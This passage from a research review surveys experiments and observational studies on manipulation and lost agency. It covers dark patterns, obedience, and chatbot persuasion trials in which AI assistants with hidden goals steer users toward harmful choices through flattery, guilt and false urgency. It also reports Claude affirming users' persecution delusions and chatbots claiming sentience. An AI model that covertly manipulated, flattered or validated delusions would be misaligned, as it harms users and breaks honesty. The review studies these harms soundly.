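Caspar and colleagues recruited 60 female students in pairs. One woman in each pair, the "agent", could press one key to earn 5p or another to earn nothing. When she earned 5p, the other woman lost 5p in some pairs and received a painful electric shock in the rest. The two then swapped roles, so both knew what the harm was like. The agent chose freely in one part of the experiment, and in another the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each press, and the women estimated the delay.

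The agents' average estimate was 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders. The estimate under orders was about the same as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down. It made no difference whether the order was to harm the other woman or to spare her. In a second experiment with 20 women, the averages were 366 milliseconds for free choice and 425 under orders. These women also rated how responsible they had felt, averaging 87% for free choice and 35% under orders.

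In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, because Caspar and colleagues didn't want the orders to influence the choices. Boredom or practice could therefore explain part of the difference. Being watched could also explain part of it, because the experimenter watched the agent closely while giving orders but looked away during the free choices.

Later studies found the effect again. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a third participant, who gave the orders. The agents showed a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed than when they chose. The commanders also showed a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders, so the feeling had not simply passed from the agents to them. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (2024) also reports longer perceived intervals under orders.

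But these replications don't show that the interval measures the sense of agency, and some psychologists doubt that it does. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which the interval seemed equally short whether or not people had acted intentionally, as long as what they perceived matched in time and place. The interval may therefore seem shorter because people perceive one event as causing the other. A 2022 review, *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, criticises the methods of earlier studies and finds that any effect of intention is small.

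The intervals also don't match what people report. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores, in patients or in the comparison group. Le and colleagues (2026) led people to believe they were sharing a task with an artificial agent that might also act. These people reported less control, but their intervals implied a stronger sense of agency. Caspar's responsibility ratings are easier to interpret than the intervals, but they bring back the problem of blame.

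Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not measure agency. Caspar and colleagues describe no penalty for disobeying, so the experimenter had not coerced anyone in Pettit's sense, though some of the women may have thought they had to obey. The women let someone else choose a key for a few minutes and remained as capable as before of choosing goals and carrying out plans. If the measure is right, the commanders in the later study felt less agency, but they still decided what happened.

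The results may be more relevant to an adversary's helpers than to the victim. The clerk who types up Mara's roster acts on the manager's orders, and might feel less responsible for the missed exam than if the idea had been the clerk's own. Caspar and colleagues suggest that feeling less responsible is one reason so many people obey orders, but they did not test whether it makes anyone more obedient.

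### Making it hard to say no

People can also lose some control of a choice and hardly feel it. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments on obstructive design by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, which Strahilevitz (2022) summarises in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. The experiments used samples of American adults weighted to match the online adult population.

In the first experiment, participants answered questions about privacy and were then told that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee after that. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody charged them.

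The researchers randomly assigned participants to a plain choice, a mild version or an aggressive version of the offer. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who chose the second had to select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began the same way, but people who kept declining had to view up to three screens of text with ten-second countdowns. They then saw a last prompt about their decision, and the researchers counted the answer "No, cancel" as accepting the plan.

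| Version | Accepted | Accepted, if drop-outs count as refusals | How free people felt to refuse (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% | 6.2 |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 5.8 |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 4.7 |

The mild version led about 15 in every 100 people to accept an offer they would have refused in its plain version. People who saw the mild version felt nearly as free to refuse as those who saw the plain one, so a survey that asked only about felt freedom would barely detect the effect. The aggressive version worsened the mood only of people who declined. A company that judged its design by complaints would therefore hear mainly from people who had resisted it.

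The second experiment had 3,777 participants and tested separate techniques. One was a trick question, "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of those who saw it answered yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of them knew afterwards that they had. The rest had apparently decided to refuse but accepted by mistake. In Swarup's terms, this is as much plan blocking (A1) as planning disruption (A2), because their decision was sound and only the action went wrong.

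Strahilevitz reports that less educated people were more vulnerable, in the sense that dark patterns changed their answers more. Among participants with no more than a high-school diploma, acceptance rose from 7.2% with a plain choice to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among those with at least a bachelor's degree, who accepted more often in both conditions, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. In the first experiment, education made a difference with the mild version but not with the aggressive one, after the researchers allowed for income and other characteristics. The researchers couldn't assign education at random, so something that goes with it, such as experience with online forms, might explain the pattern.

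In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues found little evidence that people were more careful when more money was at stake. When the monthly fee was $38.99 instead of $8.99, acceptance fell only from 19.8% to 17.3%, which was not statistically significant. This weakens the argument that regulation is unnecessary because motivated consumers will protect themselves. The higher fee may have had little effect because most people expected to avoid it, since 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would actually have cancelled.

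### Newer trials and possible remedies

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested dark patterns outside a survey, using a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie consent requests participants saw while browsing the internet. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other choices behind an extra click raised acceptance most, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. This suggests that extra steps also influence people's choices in everyday settings, although accepting cookies is a much smaller decision than choosing a career.

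Warning people is a natural remedy, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered test of warnings about manipulative chatbot messages. Each participant saw 28 messages, ten of them scripted dark patterns, with one of four versions of the warning tool or with none. The researchers measured whether people noticed the manipulation separately from whether they went along with it. Someone could easily do both. For example, everyone who sat through Luguri and Strahilevitz's countdowns must have noticed them, but some probably gave in anyway.

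Strahilevitz prefers to change the design so that saying no is as easy as saying yes. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it should also ask when they accept. People who give up out of tiredness would then be no more likely to end up with the option the company prefers. But he would still allow companies to obstruct options that few consumers want, which could leave people with unusual plans unprotected. For example, if hardly anyone in the warehouse applies for study leave, the company could make Mara's form as long as it wanted.

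### From the laboratory to the warehouse

The 64 shocks in the usual dog experiment lasted just over five minutes in total, and the first survey on the data protection plan took fifteen minutes. Studies this short may understate the harm if the effects build up, for example if Mara loses so many evenings to forms that she stops opening them. They may also overstate it, since people learn over time which button to press, or ask a colleague who knows.

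The stakes were also mild in the experiments with people, since researchers can take 5p from a volunteer but can't threaten to have her fired. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) notes a related problem in consent experiments, where participants may agree to share their data because they trust the researchers to protect it rather than because the design influenced them.

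Researchers usually try to isolate one influence at a time so they know what caused the result. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) examines preselected answers, visual tricks and obstruction, but concentrates on their separate effects rather than how they combine. Luguri and Strahilevitz showed some participants up to three techniques, all aimed at a single purchase. Mara's manager, by contrast, can change her roster, tell her she will fail and lose her leave form in the same week.

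Real adversaries can also adapt, whereas in the dog experiments jumping the barrier always ended the shock. Strahilevitz says that academics are trying to catch up with companies' in-house social scientists, who can test different versions of a page on real customers.

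## Experiments on manipulated beliefs and preferences

The countdown screens in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments were the same for everyone, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Researchers have recently used chatbots in trials with thousands of participants. Most of these trials measure whether people moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Such movement shows that the chatbot influenced them, but it is evidence of lost agency only if they also became worse at working out what is true or choosing what suits them.

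### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to building Swarup's adversary in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants each got advice from an AI assistant in three imaginary situations. Half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, while the others dealt with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

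Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, or one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options out of ten before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had secret instructions to steer the person toward a particular harmful option. The third agent had the same instructions and a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

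| Share of decisions | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The percentages for purchases come from the results section of an earlier version. Its abstract gives slightly different figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one). The latest version reports odds ratios instead. For purchases, the odds of a harmful move were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high with the agent that had tactics. For emotional problems, the ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. The tactics may have made the agent slightly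 more effective at influencing purchases, but there was no clear gain overall.

The trial by Sabour and colleagues shows that a language model can sway people without being given a list of tactics. They conclude more broadly that a hidden objective is enough, but even the agent without listed tactics had a profile of each person's personality and instructions to reason about their beliefs, desires, emotions and weaknesses.

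Most participants noticed nothing wrong. About 87% of those who talked to the manipulative agent called it helpful, as did more than three-quarters of those who talked to the agent with tactics. The agent with tactics seldom lied, and the researchers classified less than 4% of its replies as fabricating information. It mostly made the harmful option sound pleasant or drew attention away from its drawbacks, much as Jack did when he got Jill to think about layoffs.

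These results are stronger evidence of lost agency than a change of opinion would be, because the buyers had a stated budget and needs, and the agents led them to choose badly by that standard. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the needs belonged to an imaginary shopper. The researchers also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move, so some of the people who made these moves were no worse off than before. The ratings also don't show why people changed their minds, so the agents could have shaped desires (A3), corrupted beliefs (A5) or both.

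### Advice on choices with a right answer

Two other experiments used decisions with a correct answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better than the other, so a taste for risk could not justify choosing the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less.

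The chatbot influenced people just as much when the researchers told them it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Mara might therefore follow her manager's careers assistant even after reading that the company wants her to stay. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Greubel says that biased recommendations can sway even people who would have chosen very well without help.

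*The Illusion of Choice* tested an assistant that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the assistant to present the evidence selectively. People's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on people's behalf fell by up to 28 points.

This is good evidence that corrupted information makes people decide worse while they rely on it, but it doesn't show that they became less able to judge information in general. The fund experiment shows that the same readiness to take advice helps people when the adviser is honest. Someone who ignored all chatbots would have avoided the 30-point loss but missed the 20-point gain.

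### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Political questions seldom have an agreed answer, so experiments on them measure influence more easily than harm. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Language models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average across conditions, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

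Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points, whereas the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power for the initial training would add only 1.6 points.

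The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. When told to concentrate on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded, because when the researchers told another model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

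This resembles flooding, except that all the claims support the same conclusion. At 25 claims in nine minutes, the average length of a conversation, a listener has about 22 seconds to judge each one. Someone who is persuaded by good arguments may end up better informed, but at that speed she can hardly tell good arguments from bad ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that volume matters. In its first study, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. They took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI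 that beat them.

### From opinions to actions

A person's opinions and actions can change independently of each other. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

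The strategies that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight strategies tested (16.2 points). Combining all the strategies increased them the most (23.7 points). The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and increased signing mainly among those who did.

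The chatbot may have increased the agency of a supporter who had never got round to signing. One strategy, implementation intentions, prompts people to work out when and how they will act, and it raised signing by 21.2 points. In Bratman's terms, it helps them fill in a partial plan. An adversary could use the same strategy to rush people into signing something they would regret, so we can't tell from the number of signatures alone whether they gained or lost agency.

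In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked for both manipulative behaviour and its results among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. For half of those conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear and guilt.

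In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such methods when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective. Both got more people to agree to sign a petition than the cards did, but neither significantly increased donations. In the supplement task, the model changed some people's preferences but had no significant effect on whether they paid for a trial or asked to see a health adviser. Results in India also differed significantly from those in the other two countries in most comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply elsewhere.

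Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging outsiders with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing. Still, counting manipulative phrases is evidently a poor way to measure their effect on the listener. Counting changed minds doesn't show whether manipulation changed them, because Akbulut and colleagues did not separate people who gave in to pressure from those who heard a good argument.

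### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these trials, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use as they wished. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

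Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (too little to distinguish from chance) and the open conversation by 21.

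One reason the effect was so small was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A few passing remarks apparently had much less effect than a sustained argument.

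The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect. This is some evidence against the worry, illustrated by Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, that small nudges from an assistant add up. But basic income is a side issue in most conversations, whereas a careers assistant would discuss Mara's plans every time she used it. The experiment also doesn't show whether an assistant could influence what she wants for herself more or less easily than what she thinks of a government policy.

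The open conversations moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents in favour of it, so at least some of these people moved away from the right answer, whatever it is. Hearing one side of a case can mislead a sensible person in this way, and someone who later hears the other side may recover.

### The liar's dividend

Swarup's list also includes the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested the idea in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults.

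Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses from them. Falsely calling the story misinformation won a politician more support than apologising or saying nothing, and it worked among supporters of different parties. The false claim can win support by making people unsure what happened, or by rallying supporters against hostile opponents and media. People who rally may back the politician without believing the denial, so the extra support doesn't prove that anyone was deceived.

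The denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. Video may offer less protection now that convincing fakes are common. In another experiment, fact-checking removed the benefit of denying a report. The denials also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, so there was no sign of the broader damage that marks the clearest cases of A5. But reading a single denial is a weak test, since people may lose trust only after years of hearing them.

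### Defending a choice one never made

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

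In a later experiment by Johansson and Hall's team, people who chose between the same faces again after a swap became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. In a 2018 study, Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly changed people's answers to a political questionnaire and asked them to explain the altered answers. The participants' attitudes moved towards those answers, and the change was still detectable a week later.

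This suggests that an adversary could shape a person's desires without praising or arguing for anything. Suppose the staff app tells Mara that she ranked "leading a team" above "further study" in last month's survey, when she actually ranked them the other way around. If she accepts this and explains it to her manager, she may talk herself into wanting the badge. The attack starts with a false belief about her past and ends with a new preference, so it combines A5 and A3. The note she wrote in January would protect her only if nobody could edit it.

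Choice blindness also weakens some of the evidence philosophers rely on. Mara's reasons for wanting the badge may be fluent and sincere without being the reasons she came to want it. Her endorsement of the desire, which Frankfurt's test requires, could then partly result from the adversary's trick. But people usually have little at stake when they choose between two photographs of strangers. Someone who has planned for years to become a nurse would almost certainly notice if a form said she wanted to be a plumber. The swaps probably work best on weak or unsettled preferences, and people lose less agency when an adversary changes those.

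### Measuring more than influence

To distinguish lost agency from successful influence, researchers could have advisers persuade two groups of the same thing by different methods. One adviser could give warehouse workers honest arguments for becoming team leaders, while another steers workers toward the same job with flattery and false pass rates for the nursing exam. If equal numbers in both groups end up wanting to be team leaders, the advisers have had the same influence, and any remaining difference between the groups would have to come from how they were persuaded. A third group would show what people choose without an adviser.

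The researchers would first record each worker's goals and what she was willing to give up for them. Afterwards, they could tell everyone the true pass rates, to separate workers who only had a false belief from those who had learned to distrust the college. To test for desire shaping, they could tell each worker what the adviser was trying to do and ask her whether she still wants the badge, which is close to Christman's test.

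The most important measurement would come weeks later, when each worker makes a new decision without the adviser, such as choosing between two loans. If the second group chooses worse than the first, the adviser has reduced an ability that workers need for other plans. The one-month follow-up in Hackenburg and colleagues' trial couldn't show this, because it measured whether the new opinion had lasted, and an opinion can last because it was well founded.

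Ethics would limit such a study. Sabour and colleagues told participants the right answers right after the experiment, which protected them but ended any harm the researchers might have measured. A mild version could use imaginary jobs and, with participants' prior consent, delay the explanation for a few weeks. Even then, people who know a study may mislead them are likely to be more careful than Mara is with an adviser she trusts.

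## Observation of online services and AI assistants in use

People who ask an AI assistant for help with their own lives have no reason to suspect a test, and the decisions they discuss are real. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this was partly a company's study of its own product. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

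They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone "situationally disempowered". They use this term for people whose beliefs about reality are inaccurate, whose value judgements aren't authentically their own, or whose actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower him in three ways:

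- Distorted beliefs: The assistant leads him to think that the land is degraded scrub, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- Inauthentic value judgements: He knows the facts, but the conversation pushes him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come before the environment.
- Actions at odds with his values: He knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but he is short of time and asks the assistant to write his public comment. The comment doesn't express his position.

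A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They compare this to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor departs from what she considers her interest.

The models rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating depends mainly on the assistant's replies, and confirming a user's delusion counts as severe. For values and actions, it depends more on the user, for example on whether they say they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance. A conversation in which someone hands over all their decisions could therefore be rated severe even if the assistant's advice is excellent.

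### Rare in general, common in some conversations

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues point out that even low rates can amount to many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 of them would carry severe potential for distorted beliefs.

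The averages also depend on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

False beliefs came more often from Claude emphatically agreeing with users' suspicions than from invented facts, which were rare. In some cases, it replied "CONFIRMED" to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. In cases involving values, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users rarely pushed back in any of these cases.

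The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some people regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgements, but people may not notice that they have taken on another's values, and those who do may never go back and tell the assistant.

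For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Mistakes by the rating models could instead make the figures too high. More than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard for such rare events. If the models wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would come to 0.05% of all conversations, which is most of the 0.076%.

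*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people with such experiences, so these percentages don't measure how common such conversations are.

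### The rise during 2025 and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

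The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. Conversations on sensitive topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change of topics explains at most part of the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer people press thumbs down over buggy code, so a larger share of ratings comes from personal conversations. The researchers couldn't separate these causes, so the increase is weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

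Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their agency. This held even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but not when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of those users already regretted what they had done. This fits Mitelut and colleagues' argument that people won't rate a system lower for a loss they haven't noticed. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

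Sharma and colleagues tested whether training assistants to earn approval could make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and generated up to 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a preference model, a program that rates answers during training. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so training with this preference model would probably neither remove them nor strongly encourage them.

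### Attacks without an adversary

Sharma and colleagues do not assume that anyone is trying to harm the user. Claude had no secret instructions like those given to the agents in Sabour and colleagues' trial, and users often asked for what they got. Still, the effects resemble several of Swarup's attacks. Distorted beliefs correspond to the corruption of belief formation (A5), or to discouragement (A4) if the user falsely believes that a goal is out of reach. Inauthentic value judgements correspond to desire shaping (A3).

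Actions at odds with one's values are harder to classify. A person who asks what to do at every step has stopped making plans, which is closest to planning disruption (A2), although Swarup treats surrendering decisions to AI as an extreme case of A3. The man with the forest comment had a sound plan that went wrong when he carried it out, which looks more like plan blocking (A1).

Option restriction (A6) has no counterpart, because the definition deliberately excludes a person's circumstances. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered. If Mara's manager closed off every other job and she then made a clear-sighted decision to stay, she would count as empowered too.

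Sharma and colleagues also say that situational disempowerment isn't the same as diminished agency, because someone can act effectively on values that aren't authentically theirs. This depends partly on the definition, since that person has lost some agency if agency includes choosing one's own goals. The two also differ because agency is a capacity and the researchers measured outcomes. For example, the man whose comment misstated his position can still write a better one. A loss of capacity is more likely in users who consulted Claude about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had made these users dependent or they had already found such decisions hard.

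### People who feel more capable

Many people say that AI has given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google, draws on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, mostly in their homes and offices. The experience they reported most often was a stronger sense of agency. One parent in Singapore, who had known nothing about autism services, used a chatbot to learn enough to judge their son's clinicians.

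These gains seemed to matter more to people than mistakes did. Rhonda (a pseudonym), an American business owner, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It kept generating messages that the slides were nearly ready, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She went on using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Some people also worried about what they were losing. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Lila kept having ChatGPT revise the same e-mails because she assumed its writing was better than hers, then blamed herself for wasting time. Few people felt that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, government or the technology itself.

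People with unstable lives gained the most. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, who was secure and already confident, used AI only to look things up and noticed no change in his agency.

Beacock and colleagues stress that people who feel more capable may not actually be more capable. Without the chatbot, Angela might have left her partner anyway, or she might have stayed for years. The researchers also chose people who used AI every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had found chatbots unhelpful and given up on them.

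Angela's story also shows how hard it is to interpret a transcript. If a chatbot told a woman that her partner was abusive and that she must leave, Sharma and colleagues' models might well flag the conversation for value judgement distortion. But if the partner really was abusive and she had wanted to leave for months, the same conversation may have helped her act on values she already held. An observer would need to know about her life outside the chat to tell the two cases apart.

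### Audits of subscriptions and the Amazon case

Regulators have looked for manipulative design across whole markets. In early 2024, officials from 26 countries examined the websites and apps of 642 businesses that sold subscriptions. ICPEN (2024), the network of consumer protection agencies that organised the sweep, reported that 75.7% used at least one dark pattern and 66.8% used two or more. GPEN (2024), a network of privacy regulators, coordinated a sweep of 1,010 websites and apps. GALA's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada Uncovers Dark Patterns on Majority of Websites* reports that 97% of them used deceptive patterns.

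A newer European sweep, reported in March 2026 by Ireland's consumer watchdog, the CCPC (2026), covered misleading discounts rather than obstruction. The 2024 figures also include other dark patterns, so they are a poor measure of obstruction alone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said only that many of the sites "may use" such patterns. Inspectors can see that a cancel button is hard to find, but not how many customers gave up looking for it.

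A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can make a company hand over its documents. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. Prime then cost $139 a year. According to Fortune (2025), the FTC described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. People inside Amazon called it "Iliad", apparently after Homer's long poem.

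The FTC also quoted internal remarks that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer". Such internal language is better evidence of motive than any audit could provide, but it isn't conclusive. The remarks show that some employees knew people were getting subscriptions they didn't want. The nickname suggests that employees knew cancelling was tedious, but not that anyone made it tedious on purpose.

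Five days before the trial in the FTC's lawsuit over Amazon Prime, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, so no jury decided whether the cancellation process was unlawful. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let people cancel by the same method they had used to sign up. It maintained that it had always followed the law. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), it also said it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier.

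The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The figure includes people who never knew they had signed up, so it is not a count of people who tried to cancel and failed. Most of those affected probably lost little, because they paid for a service they didn't want but could otherwise live as before.

### Posts that change the subject

Governments also try to influence people online, and observers can easily misjudge their methods. People had long suspected the Chinese government of secretly paying as many as 2 million people to post on social media as if they were ordinary citizens. Many academics and most journalists and activists said these posts argued for the government's side.

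King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, used leaked e-mails from a local propaganda office to find out what the government's fabricated posts contained. The posts mostly avoided argument and praised the country and its revolutionary history, often in bursts when there was a risk of protest. King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million of them a year and concluded that it wanted to distract the public.

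The earlier mistake is understandable, because the posts that users openly accused of being fake did mostly argue for the government. People notice and accuse those who argue with them, so anyone who studied only the accused posts would have missed the ones that were actually fake.

The leaked e-mails show what the government posted but not whether the posts worked. Readers may have lost track of a scandal, as in the flooding that Hahn and colleagues simulated, or they may have scrolled past the slogans. To measure the effect, researchers would have to know what people would have read and discussed without the posts.

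Other campaigns do make arguments. In the Philippines, the investigative journalism centre PCIJ reported that supporters of Vice President Sara Duterte filled comment sections with the same talking points about her use of public funds. One news post in March 2025 drew over 26,000 comments, most repeating the same argument. PCIJ thinks the purpose was to make her supporters look like a majority. If that works, it distorts people's beliefs about what others think and may discourage critics who conclude that they are alone. But sincere supporters also repeat each other, so we can't tell from the comments alone how many people took part in a campaign.

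### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companion apps offer simulated friends and romantic partners, and their makers generally earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

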